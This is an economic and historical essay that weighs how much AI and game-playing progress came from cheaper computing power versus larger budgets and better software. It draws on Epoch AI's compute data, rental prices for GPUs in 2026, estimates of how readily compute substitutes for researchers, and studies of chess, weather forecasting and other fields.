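Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the largest models has grown by a factor of 4.17 a year since 2018. Compute is budget divided by price, so this factor is the product of the yearly growth in spending and in price-performance, and logarithms give each one's share. If price-performance grew by a factor of 1.49 a year, cheaper computing accounts for ln(1.49) / ln(4.17) = 0.399 / 1.428, or 28 percent of the growth. The other 72 percent comes from developers spending more on chips and running them for longer.

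However, the 4.17 figure starts in 2018 and the 1.49 figure in 2023, and the second covers all AI chips sold rather than the ones that trained these models. If price-performance grew 33 percent a year throughout, the rate in the 2022 study, the share falls to 20 percent. At 66 percent a year, the upper end of Epoch's interval, it rises to 35 percent. These data therefore support only a rough estimate of a fifth to a third.

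Epoch's own decomposition divides the growth differently. Chip speed grew by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips by 1.69 and the length of the training run by 1.53. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for 27 percent of the growth, more chips for 41 percent and longer runs for 33 percent. The 27 percent does not confirm the earlier 28 percent, because it measures speed per chip rather than per dollar. A laboratory that replaces its chips with ones twice as fast and twice as expensive gains speed but no price-performance. Nvidia's launch prices have risen by 14.8 percent a year since 2007, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, so cheaper computing probably accounts for less than 27 percent of the growth.

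Longer training runs also cost more, because a developer either rents machines for more hours or gives up other uses of its own. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are uneconomic and expects the largest language models to reach that limit around 2027. Developers would then need even more chips to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

AI developers have so far been able to pay for more compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Even if chips had stopped improving, Anthropic could have bought four times as much compute each year. Price matters more for the market as a whole, where spending has grown more slowly. The computing power of the AI chips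 sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and annual growth of 49 percent in price-performance would explain 44 percent of that.

Sutton's essay covers 70 years, and price looks far more important over that period. The 2022 study cites an estimate by the research group AI Impacts that the price-performance of ordinary processors has risen tenfold every 7.7 years since 1940, which is about a billionfold improvement over 70 years. To get the same increase from spending, a project that started with a budget of $1,000 would have needed a trillion dollars by the end. It is hard to see how a deep search could have beaten the world chess champion in 1997 without cheaper computing.

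Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, mostly because of increased spending rather than cheaper computing. Two of Sutton's four cases, Go and the deep networks that took over computer vision, belong mainly to this period, which began well before he wrote. His explanation, cheaper computing, fits chess and the early speech systems well, but the other two cases also depended on companies becoming willing to spend far more.

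These shares don't show what spending would have been if prices had stayed the same, though. Fifteen years of 33 percent annual growth in computing per dollar make computing about 70 times cheaper. A training run that costs $100 million today would have cost about $7 billion at the prices of 15 years earlier, and perhaps nobody would have paid for it. If so, cheaper computing also caused some of the spending, and how much depends on how strongly developers respond to price. Investors may also have put in more money because larger models kept getting better, which would have happened at a steady price too.

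### The rise in rents in 2026

*The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that the price of renting an Nvidia H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Companies that rent out chips had almost none left, and some customers were renewing their H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. Rents for the H100 and the A100, both older Nvidia chips, had fallen over the spring and summer of 2025 and then settled, as a16z's *Charts of the Week* showed that November. Most people in the business had expected further falls as the more efficient Blackwell chips arrived.

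Rents kept rising until the autumn, but published figures for the increase differ. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* put the rise since January at 160 percent for the H200 (a version of the H100 with more memory), 120 percent for the Blackwell B200 and 35 percent for the H100. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, gave 143, 111 and 54 percent for the same three chips. Both sets of figures came from the venture-capital firm a16z, which got them from Ornn Data, a company that tracks rental prices.

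The second set of figures may not measure the rise in rents since January. Asianet also reported that a16z had compared rents with what they would have been if chips lost value steadily over six years, and found them between 9 and 143 percent higher. iXBT gives the same two numbers as the increases for the A100 and the H200, so its writer may have mistaken one measure for the other. This explanation isn't perfect, because if the H200's rent had risen 160 percent, it should be more than 160 percent above a line that started in January and fell. The 160 and 35 percent figures are still safer for the rise itself.

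Other data suggest caution about the size of these increases. *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, cites another tracker, Silicon Data, which had the H100 rising from just under $2 an hour in January to nearly $3 in August, and the B200 from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. The B200 increase is roughly 15 percent, compared with 120 percent in Ornn's data. The size of the increase also depends on the starting date. The investor Tomasz Tunguz wrote that Ornn's B200 price had more than doubled in six weeks, from $2.31 in early March to $4.95, but he was measuring from a low point. According to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia*, B200 rents had dropped about 23 percent below their January level during the first quarter.

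The price of an H100 hour also depends on how it is measured. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared an index of completed rentals, at $2.74, with the median advertised price, at $3.53. The data-center company Nebius had raised its asking price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Advertised prices cover on-demand rentals, but most of the market uses private contracts of six months or more, and SemiAnalysis found that advertised prices often change only after contract prices do. The companies that publish these figures also have a stake in them. SemiAnalysis arranges some rentals, and a16z has invested in Ornn, which is building a futures market for computing, according to a16z crypto's *Investing in Ornn*.

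Still, every source reports that rents rose. For a developer who rents, a 35 percent increase cancels nine months of progress at 49 percent a year, and a 160 percent increase cancels 2.4 years. Laboratories that owned their chips or had already signed long contracts were largely protected.

### Scarcity or higher costs?

Rents could have risen because chips became more expensive to make or because more people wanted them. Nobody needs to manufacture an H100 again to rent it out, so a rise in its rent mostly reflects competition among buyers. The supply of computing power was also still growing 2.5-fold a year, and makers would probably have sold less if manufacturing costs had been the main problem. Epoch AI estimated in May that demand for tokens, the pieces of words that language models read and write, was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

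Ornn Data's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, keep older GPUs worth using. Ornn stands to benefit from that conclusion, but SemiAnalysis also found that the older H100 can still give the most performance per dollar for some training work, though the newest systems suit the largest models better.

Memory costs did play a part. SemiAnalysis reported that in early 2026 contract prices for two common kinds of memory chip were heading for four and five times their level of a year before. Server makers then raised their prices by much more than the extra cost of the parts, and some data-center operators delayed or canceled new installations. That left fewer new chips to rent and made the old ones more valuable. By the spring, SemiAnalysis reported that memory prices had risen sixfold in a year, and in July Blockworks' *Friday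 Charts*, a financial newsletter, reported a tenfold rise for DRAM, the main type of working memory. Gopal and Jayaprakash reported for Reuters that Nebius raised its charges for memory by about 41 percent, twice the percentage increase for GPUs.

Even this price increase is mostly an indirect result of scarcity. The cost of making a memory chip can't have risen tenfold within a year, so most of the increase went to manufacturers as profit. Blockworks noted that shares in Micron, a large memory maker, had not even doubled, so investors seem to have expected the increase to be temporary. Higher profits usually lead companies to build more factories, although those take years. Whether chips will keep improving at the old rate is a separate question that depends on the physical limits of manufacturing.

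The price that matters for Sutton's argument is the one developers pay, whether it reflects cost or scarcity. But a shortage can end, and by November this one seemed to be easing. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* relayed a report by The Information that Ornn's B200 price fell 8.8 percent between 8 and 24 November and that one executive had seen multi-year rents for some advanced chips drop by 30 to 40 percent within weeks. Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* reported that SpaceX had cut its price to smaller customers for Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, and that Anthropic did not plan to renew a lease on about 50,000 H200s.

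The fall affected only part of the market and reversed only part of the earlier rise. tradingcenter.it's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis* reported SemiAnalysis's estimate that contract rents for two of the newest chips, the B300 and GB300, dropped by 10 percent in November. It also quoted Elon Musk, whose company rents out such machines, as saying that the price of large, well-connected clusters was still rising. If Ornn's B200 price was 120 percent above its January level before it fell by 8.8 percent, it was still about twice as high as in January. SemiAnalysis had written in the spring that rents were more likely to keep rising than to fall, and they did keep rising for about half a year.

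### The price of people

The relative price of computing also depends on the cost of labor, which has not fallen for workers in general. Poleg's *The Price of Compute Collapsed. The Price of Labor Didn't* compares the price of the most cost-effective 32-bit chip with the Employment Cost Index, an official US measure of what employers pay in wages and benefits, with both set to 100 in 2010. The price of computing fell sharply while the cost of labor kept rising. Poleg warns that the gap does not show how easily one can replace the other, because an hour of work and a unit of computing do not perform the same task.

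A more serious problem with using the index here is that it covers all civilian workers. AI researchers are a small group, and a few companies with rapidly growing budgets compete to hire them, so their pay could easily have risen much faster than the average. Much of that pay also comes as shares, whose value can multiply after a company grants them, so salaries alone would understate what a researcher costs.

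If price-performance grows by 49 percent a year, the price of a calculation falls by a third each year. Computing then becomes 35 percent cheaper relative to labor each year if pay rises by 3 percent, and 55 percent cheaper if pay rises by 50 percent. Fast-rising pay at the leading laboratories would therefore give them a stronger incentive to use more compute than a company that hires ordinary programmers would have.

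In 2026, computing became more expensive relative to labor for most renters, for the first time in years, because rental prices rose faster than almost any employer raises pay. A developer whose H100 rental price rose 35 percent would have had to raise its engineers' pay by 35 percent to keep the relative price the same. For H200s, the raise would have been 160 percent.

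## Do AI developers replace researchers with computing power when it gets cheaper?

Cheaper computing leads developers to move their budgets from people to machines only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, is above 1. Few economists have measured σ for AI research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI researchers who knew of no good estimate and looked to other parts of the economy, such as manufacturing. Estimates for AI research range from about zero to 2.6, and much of the disagreement comes from what researchers count as the compute input.

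### How σ works

A production function gives the output that a combination of inputs produces. The constant-elasticity version is

F(K, L) = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here K is the compute used for research, L is labor, F is the research effort they produce together, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of compute. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, so economists use its limit, K^γ·L^(1−γ), called the Cobb-Douglas function. As σ approaches zero, F approaches the smaller of K and L.

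Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit each of compute and staff, γ is 0.5, and compute grows a hundredfold while the staff stays the same. Research effort rises 35-fold if σ is 2.58 and tenfold if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, it nearly doubles, and more compute could never take it past double. If σ is zero, it doesn't rise at all.

A laboratory minimizing the cost of a given research effort chooses the ratio of compute to staff K/L = [γ/(1−γ)]^σ × (w/r)^σ, where w is pay and r is the price of a unit of compute. If compute becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to pay and σ is 2.58, the laboratory uses (1/0.9)^2.58 = 1.31 times as much compute per employee, and its spending on compute rises by 18 percent relative to its spending on staff. If σ is zero, the ratio of compute to staff doesn't change, and relative spending on compute falls by 10 percent. Economists can therefore infer σ from how firms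 respond to price changes.

### Four laboratories, 2014 to 2024

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, did this for DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do AI research would run short of compute for experiments. Taking logarithms of the cost-minimizing ratio gives

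ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

so σ is the slope of a line through the data, with one point for each firm in each year. Whitfill and Wu gave each firm its own constant, so that lasting differences between, say, DeepMind and DeepSeek would not affect the slope. They report 27 observations, although the years they list add up to 25.

Whitfill and Wu had to estimate most of the numbers. Their staff counts came from PitchBook, a business database that does not separate researchers from sales or operations staff. For pay, they used financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and filled the gaps from job postings, salary websites and news reports. They calculated the price of compute by dividing the rent for the GPUs each firm was probably using by the number of calculations those GPUs can do. Their estimates of how much research compute each firm used were the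 weakest. They added up the training compute of each firm's known models in a given year, or repeated the previous year's figure if the firm released no major model, and counted one third of the total as research compute. They took that fraction from a report in The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI spent a dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024, and applied it to every firm and year.

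The regression estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. A simulation that allowed for errors in the data raised the standard error to 0.66, but the estimate is still well above 1. On this evidence, compute and researchers are strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then tried another way of counting. Researchers at a leading laboratory often need to know whether an idea works at the size of the newest model, and as models grow, each such test takes more compute. So they replaced compute in the production function with the number of near-frontier experiments a firm could run, E = xK/T, where T is the compute used for training. If a firm can predict full-size results from experiments a thousandth as large, x is 1,000. The regression becomes

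ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + (1−σ) ln T + constant

This time the estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken literally, a σ of zero means that additional researchers achieve nothing unless the number of large experiments grows with them.

### Why the answers differ

Both regressions start from the fact that laboratories have spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. The price of a single calculation fell over the decade while pay did not. By that measure, firms spent relatively more on the input that was getting cheaper, so compute and researchers must be substitutes. But the price of a full-size experiment rose. At Epoch AI's recent growth rates, training compute rises 4.17-fold a year and price-performance 1.49-fold, so a frontier training run costs about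 2.8 times as much each year. If firms spent relatively more on experiments even as they got more expensive, they must have found them hard to do without, so experiments and researchers look like complements.

Whitfill and Wu give a statistical argument against the simple regression. If it were correct, adding training compute to it should not have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate fell sharply. This test is weaker than it looks, because they calculated research compute as a third of training compute. The same series, with any errors in it, therefore appears on both sides of the equation, which tends to make training compute explain nearly everything and leave little for prices to explain.

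The fixed fraction causes a more basic problem for the frontier version. If K is always a third of T, then E, the number of large experiments, is always x/3. The regression is supposed to show how firms trade experiments against staff, but the fixed fraction keeps the number of experiments constant. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that this estimate could be badly wrong for that reason.

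The price of a calculation is usually the relevant price for choosing between methods. A company that wants software to read X-rays needs a certain level of accuracy, and the compute required for it does not grow when OpenAI trains a larger model, so the simple regression fits this decision better. The frontier version fits a laboratory that must keep up with the largest models, because a test on a small model may not show whether an idea works at that scale.

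However, neither regression covers a choice between a general method and an engineered one. All four firms were already building neural networks, and the employees in the data mostly improved or supported general methods instead of writing rules for particular tasks. An industry can also raise its compute per worker by abandoning hand-built systems, as speech and vision researchers did. So σ should be higher in the history Sutton describes than inside these laboratories, but this data doesn't measure the difference.

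### How fragile is 2.58?

Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions with different samples and assumptions. They call the results qualitatively similar, which is true of the frontier version but less true of the simple one.

| Sample or method | Observations | σ, all research compute (standard error) | σ, frontier experiments (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
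| 2020 onward | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local pay used to predict the relative price | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Calculating the price of compute differently lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1. If compute was getting cheaper faster than GPU rents suggest, for instance because better algorithms let researchers do more with each calculation, then the same rise in compute per employee was a response to a larger price change, so σ must be smaller. The estimate for 2020 onward is also too imprecise to rule out a σ of 1.

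Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), whose co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They also cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. That is a ratio of nine to one, whereas the regressions assume one to three, though the two sources may define training differently. If the assumed ratio is wrong by the same factor every year, the slope doesn't change, but if laboratories used a growing share of their compute for experiments as they grew, the true σ is higher than the estimate. The staff counts could also lead to an underestimate of σ, because OpenAI hired many people for its products after ChatGPT, and counting them makes compute per researcher look lower than it was.

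The most serious problem is that pay rose, compute became cheaper, and investors put more money into larger models, all in the same decade. More years of data from the same firms would not fix this. A firm that scaled up because chips were cheap would look the same in this data as one that scaled up because investors had seen larger models improve. Whitfill and Wu tried to separate the two by using only the part of the relative price that local pay for skilled workers could predict. But local pay probably rose over the same period, so it has the same problem. With four firms, there isn't enough variation within a single year to do much better.

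Market prices may also differ from what the laboratories pay. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic, and both rent computers to the companies they fund.

The rise in chip rental prices in 2026 could provide a better test, because compute became more expensive relative to labor while AI companies kept growing. If σ is 2.58, a lab that rents H100s at a 35 percent higher price should cut its compute per researcher by about 54 percent once its contracts expire, whereas if σ is zero, it should not cut at all. These predictions differ enough that even rough figures from a few companies that rent their chips would help.

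### Evidence from vision research

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) uses data on 151 computer-vision models published between 2012 and 2021 to estimate how much compute and human skill contributed to each model's improvement over earlier ones. It does not use prices. The models worked on two standard tests: ImageNet, where a program labels pictures, and MS COCO, where it finds objects in them.

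To measure skill, they trained a neural network on the records of 49,251 machine-learning papers. It used the authors' past publications, citations and grants to predict how often a new paper would be cited and the quality of the journal or conference that would accept it. The network had to compress all its information about the authors into a single number, which the researchers used as the team's human capital. On papers not used in training, this number predicted citations and journal quality several times better than simple measures such as past citation counts. But citations are an imperfect sign of skill, and the number has no natural unit.

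Across both tests, 1 percent more compute was associated with 0.15 to 0.18 percent faster progress, and 1 percent more human capital with 0.28 to 0.30 percent. If σ is 1, these figures imply that the best share of a budget to spend on compute is between 29 and 44 percent, depending on the test and the version of the model. Most fields of US academic science and engineering spend less than 20 percent of their research money on equipment.

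To check whether σ was 1, the researchers then added a term to the equation that would be zero if it was, and re-estimated the equation on 10,000 random resamples of the data. The estimates of σ clustered tightly around 1, and slightly above it for the tests with the most data. The researchers' formula approximates the constant-elasticity function near σ = 1, so it is more reliable for showing that σ is close to 1 than for measuring a value far from 1.

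Besiroglu and colleagues avoid the main weakness of the laboratory study by comparing models published in the same year, so a decade of falling prices cannot produce their result by itself. But teams with more compute may also be better in ways that their publication records don't show, which would make compute look more productive than it is. The models they studied are also small by current standards.

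If σ were exactly 1, the share of research money spent on compute would stay the same however cheap compute became. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites a compute share of about two thirds for AI companies, well above the 29 to 44 percent for vision. The higher share could be the result of a σ above 1 and several years of cheaper chips. It could also occur with a σ of 1 if research on language models depends more on compute than research on vision did, so the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

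Tadepalli's October 2026 model uses a σ of 0.61, which is sometimes mistaken for another estimate of how easily compute can replace researchers. His σ describes how easily one research task can replace another. He took the value from GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of automation, where it was based on data about capital and labor in the wider economy, and he says no estimate exists for the quantity he needs. His model also includes only the compute that runs AI systems doing research, not the compute used for experiments and training.

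The model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of compute. For AI progress to speed itself up without more chips or people, both must improve fast enough. Capability does so if a certain ratio exceeds 1. σ affects this ratio only through a factor of 1/(1−σ), so the ratio is 3.45 at σ = 0.61 and would still be about 1.3 at σ = 0. Learning σ exactly would therefore remove only 2 percent of the uncertainty in the simulations, while learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent. The economic account of the bitter lesson is much more sensitive to σ, because it depends on whether σ is above or below 1.

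### What each value would mean

If the price-performance of compute grows 49 percent a year and pay grows 3 percent, compute becomes about 35 percent cheaper relative to labor each year. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, is 2.58, compute per employee then triples every year and spending on compute doubles relative to pay. Cheaper computing would therefore shift budgets from researchers to compute, as the economic account requires. In Acemoglu's model, a hundredfold increase in compute per engineer would also make inventing techniques that work with compute about 17 times more rewarding, relative to inventing techniques that work with labor. But this can't go on for long, because pay would fall from half of combined spending on pay and compute to about 3 percent in five years.

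If σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, is 1, compute per employee grows by about half each year while each input's share of the budget stays the same. Inventors' incentive to favor one input over the other doesn't grow. General methods still benefit because their developers get more compute for the same money, but the benefit is much smaller than the fall in price. According to the vision estimates, ten times the compute with the same team speeds up progress by only 40 to 50 percent.

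If σ is close to zero, cheaper chips make researchers the scarce input, and a laboratory spends a larger share of its budget on them. That would remove the economic reason to expect cheap computing to push people out of AI research. It would not refute Sutton, who wants people to keep inventing better ways to search and learn. Whitfill and Wu mostly counted people who do that work.

For the choice between methods, σ seems most likely to be about 1 or somewhat higher. The vision study supports this without relying on price trends, and the laboratory estimates fall toward this range when the sample is recent or compute prices are calculated differently. The zero estimate depends on an input that never varied. If σ is near 1, falling prices still help general methods, but they cannot explain why laboratories shifted so much of their spending to compute. Most of that shift would have to come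 from something else, such as new methods that used compute better or investors' belief that larger models would keep improving.

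## How much of past progress came from more computing power?

Sutton claims that general methods won because computing got cheaper, which can be true only if additional compute produced much of the progress. Chess, weather forecasting and a few other fields offer a better test of this than laboratory budgets, since a company can spend heavily on compute that does little for it. These fields have decades of numerical records, and some of their old software still runs. Estimates of compute's share of the progress range from 30 to 94 percent. The studies were published between 2013 and 2022 and mostly cover systems older than today's language models, so they are evidence about the history Sutton describes rather than about current AI.

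### Dividing the credit

The more direct method is to run old and new programs on the same machine, so any difference in performance must come from the software. Running one program on both an old and a new machine isolates the effect of the hardware. Chess suits this method because its rules haven't changed.

The alternative is to collect the performance and compute use of many systems over the years and fit a line through the points. The slope gives the gain that accompanies, say, ten times more compute. R², a number between 0 and 1, is the proportion of the variation in performance that the line accounts for. People often read R² as the share of progress due to compute, which can be badly wrong if software improved over the same years.

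Suppose that every five years machines get ten times faster, which adds 100 points to a program's score, and programmers' new ideas add another 100. The score then rises by 200 points for every tenfold increase in compute. A straight line fitted to the score against the logarithm of compute has an R² of 1, although faster machines caused only half of the gain.

### Five fields, 1957 to 2021

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, fitted such lines for chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, and concluded that compute explains 49 to 94 percent of the improvement. They measured progress in chess and Go by Elo ratings, which are based on results between players. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64 percent of the available points. For weather they used the error in US government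 temperature forecasts, and for protein folding a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a predicted shape matches the real one. For oil they used the proportion of BP's exploratory offshore wells that succeeded.

They also ran a stricter test, reported in an appendix, that compared the change in performance from one observation to the next with the change in compute. This removes the shared upward trend that inflates R² in the invented example.

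| Field | Gain with ten times the compute | R² | Same gain, estimated from changes | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo | 0.88 | 93 Elo | 0.03 |
| Go | 246 Elo | 0.49 | 209 Elo | 0.24 |
| Weather, 3 days ahead | 0.33 °F less error | 0.94 | 0.21 °F | 0.37 |
| Weather, 7 days ahead | 0.30 °F less error | 0.73 | 0.17 °F (not significant) | 0.03 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points | 0.87 | 7.5 points | 0.95 |
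| Oil (BP) | 43 percentage points | 0.85 | 22 percentage points | 0.18 |

The chess result differs most when one looks only at changes. The compute that chess programs used grew 38 percent a year, and their ratings rose by 37.6 points a year. The main estimate is 242 points for each tenfold increase in compute, which would account for about 90 percent of that rise. The estimate from changes is 93 points, which would account for only 35 percent. The estimate from changes is probably too low, because errors in the compute figures affect it more and because programmers may need years to exploit a new machine, as Thompson and colleagues point out. The two estimates also use different numbers of observations, 82 for the changes and 31 for the main result.

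The protein figures rest on five models, since hardly any of the roughly 200 papers reviewed reported how much compute they had used. In a cleaner experiment in the appendix, a single program, Rosetta, calculated more candidate structures for each protein. Ten times the compute raised its score by 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100, according to the results table. (The text gives 3 to 8 percent, apparently because of a scaling error.) On the hardest proteins, the kind behind the 6.7-point figure, Rosetta gained only 0.3 points. Most of the 6.7 points must therefore have come from better programs that also used more compute.

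The oil result covers only BP. The researchers had data on four companies but dropped two for having too few observations and Chevron because its success rate jumped implausibly between 0 and 100 percent. They also removed a time trend, reasoning that companies drill the easy oil first, and the R² of 0.85 applies only to what remained. They estimate that growing difficulty lowers the success rate by 14 percentage points a year, while BP's growth in compute would raise it by only about 10. BP's success rate should therefore have fallen by roughly 4 points every year for two decades, which is hard to believe and suggests that the regression could not separate the effect of compute from the time trend.

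It is clearer how compute helps in weather prediction. Forecasters divide the atmosphere into blocks and calculate how each affects its neighbors, and halving the size of the blocks in all three dimensions takes eight times as much compute. The European forecasting center reduced the width of its blocks from 210 kilometers in 1979 to 9 in 2016. The same refinement in every dimension would take about 12,700 times as much compute. But forecasters calculate with equations of physics that people wrote down, and oil companies do the same with equations for seismic waves. These systems are full of human knowledge, and they improved a great deal with more compute. So even if compute accounts for a large share of progress in such fields, that is not evidence for general methods, and it counts against Sutton's view that built-in knowledge tends to get in the way of using more computation.

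Thompson and colleagues base their claim that computing power caused the progress on experiments by engineers in each field, not on statistics. For example, before the US weather agency asks for a faster computer, it tests a forecast by letting it run for twice as long. They add that the owners of these systems would not have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on machines that didn't help. Both arguments are good evidence that more computing power improves performance, but they don't show how much of the progress came from it, because an owner would buy a faster machine whether it supplied 30 percent of the progress or 90 percent.

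### Cheaper machines or bigger budgets?

Sutton's explanation also requires the extra compute to have come from falling prices. Thompson and colleagues reconstructed the cost of chess and Go systems and found that it improved by about 48 percent a year in chess and 117 percent in Go. These figures presumably mean growth in compute per dollar, since a price can't fall by more than 100 percent. The programs' compute use grew more slowly, by 38 percent a year in chess and 95 percent in Go, so cheaper computing could account for all the growth in both games over the whole period.

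But the famous victories came when spending was unusually high. The cost of chess systems peaked in 1996 and 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue played Kasparov, and has fallen since. The cost of Go systems peaked in 2008, when the program MoGo ran on a supercomputer, and again in 2016, when AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. Higher spending seems to have brought these wins forward by some years, though cheaper computing would have made them possible later, on ordinary budgets.

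### Algorithms in six domains

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, an earlier review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, Grace (2013) attributed more of the progress to software. Grace found that gains from better algorithms were 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware, which puts hardware's share between half and two thirds. In chess, where ratings had risen by about 50 points a year for four decades, the estimates of hardware's effect were very noisy but consistent with a share of about half. Hardware's share was also about half in Go and a set of physics simulations. Grace could not estimate it for factoring large numbers, because the record-setters had also used about ten thousand times more processor time since 1990.

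Hardware's share of progress varies widely from case to case. In one type of linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under constraints, algorithms became 3,300 times faster and hardware 1,600 times faster, so hardware's share is 48 percent on a logarithmic scale. Between 1970 and 1995, faster computers sped up simulations of magnetic materials by a factor of a thousand and better algorithms by a factor of ten million, so hardware's share on the same scale is 30 percent.

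Grace warned that people tend to write about algorithms that have improved quickly. The figures for magnetic materials come from a report that argued for investment in large simulations. Contests with dates and rules set in advance are less open to this bias. In contests for programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, performance on fixed hardware improved by only 5 to 15 percent a year, much more slowly than retrospective surveys of the same problem suggest. The same caution applies to the 2010 claim by the US president's science advisers that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, a paper on the history of algorithms, lists this among the bold claims about the subject.

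### Chess on equal hardware

In the 1970s the computer scientist Ken Thompson played versions of his chess machine, Belle, against each other, one searching further ahead than the other. Each extra level of search added about 200 Elo points for versions rated between 1,400 and 2,000, and less for stronger versions. An extra level takes about six times as much compute, according to an estimate that Grace cites, so each doubling of compute added about 77 points at the lower ratings. The Deep Blue team planned on 200 points for every tenfold increase in speed, or about 60 per doubling.

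Later experiments found that the gain depends heavily on how much compute a program already has. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke (2021) had Stockfish 8, which predates the program's neural network, play copies of itself with half the thinking time, and repeated this twelve times. The individual results fluctuate, so the table averages them in groups of four.

| Positions searched per move | Elo rating | Average loss per halving |
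|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million to 1.1 million | 3,302 to 3,205 | 24 |
| 1.1 million to 68,000 | 3,205 to 2,802 | 101 |
| 68,000 to 4,300 | 2,802 to 1,903 | 225 |

The first halving of Stockfish's thinking time lowered its rating by only 14 points, so the copy with twice the time scored about 52 percent. A program that already searches far ahead presumably changes its chosen move less often when it searches a little further. Yet the line that Thompson and colleagues fitted through six decades of chess programs has a constant slope of 73 points per doubling of compute. Part of the reason may be that programmers kept replacing programs that had stopped benefiting much from speed with ones that still did, and the regression attributes the resulting improvement to compute.

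Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) also estimated that Stockfish would have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 desktop computer, a date that Thompson and colleagues repeat. Hippke later replaced general ratings of processor speed with measurements of Stockfish on old machines, which moved the date to 1997. The chess programs that people ran on PCs reached that level only around 2006. So the better software was equivalent to roughly nine years of hardware progress, though matching speeds to years could be wrong by a factor of a few.

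The reverse experiment, running an old program on a new machine, is harder. Hippke tried it after Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, offered prizes for it in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*. Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, lost all 1,000 games against a modern Stockfish, so the results couldn't show how much weaker it was. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* therefore compares two versions closer in age, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. The old version needed 32 times as much compute to match the new one. Good desktop processors became eight times faster in those years, and eight times as much compute gained Stockfish 3 only 189 points.

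Hippke compared the 189 points gained from hardware with the gap between the two versions, which was 379 points on one rating list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests, and concluded that compute explains 30 to 50 percent of the progress. But both tests gave the two versions similar computing power, so the gaps measure only software. Total progress is the software gap plus the hardware gain, which lowers compute's share to between 23 and 33 percent. Measured in doublings of computing power, hardware contributed three and software the equivalent of five, which puts compute's share at 38 percent. The measurements don't fit together perfectly, because if gains shrink with speed, three of the five doublings should have closed more than half of the gap. The games were also very short, at 30 seconds or less. About a third is still a reasonable estimate for these eight years, when chess programs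 were already so fast that extra speed added little.

### Deep Blue's special chips

Sutton emphasizes massive search in his account of the 1997 match, and Deep Blue did examine about 200 million positions a second. It was an IBM supercomputer with 30 nodes, each with 16 chips that could only play chess. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) recalls that the team at first emphasized speed, and that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster.

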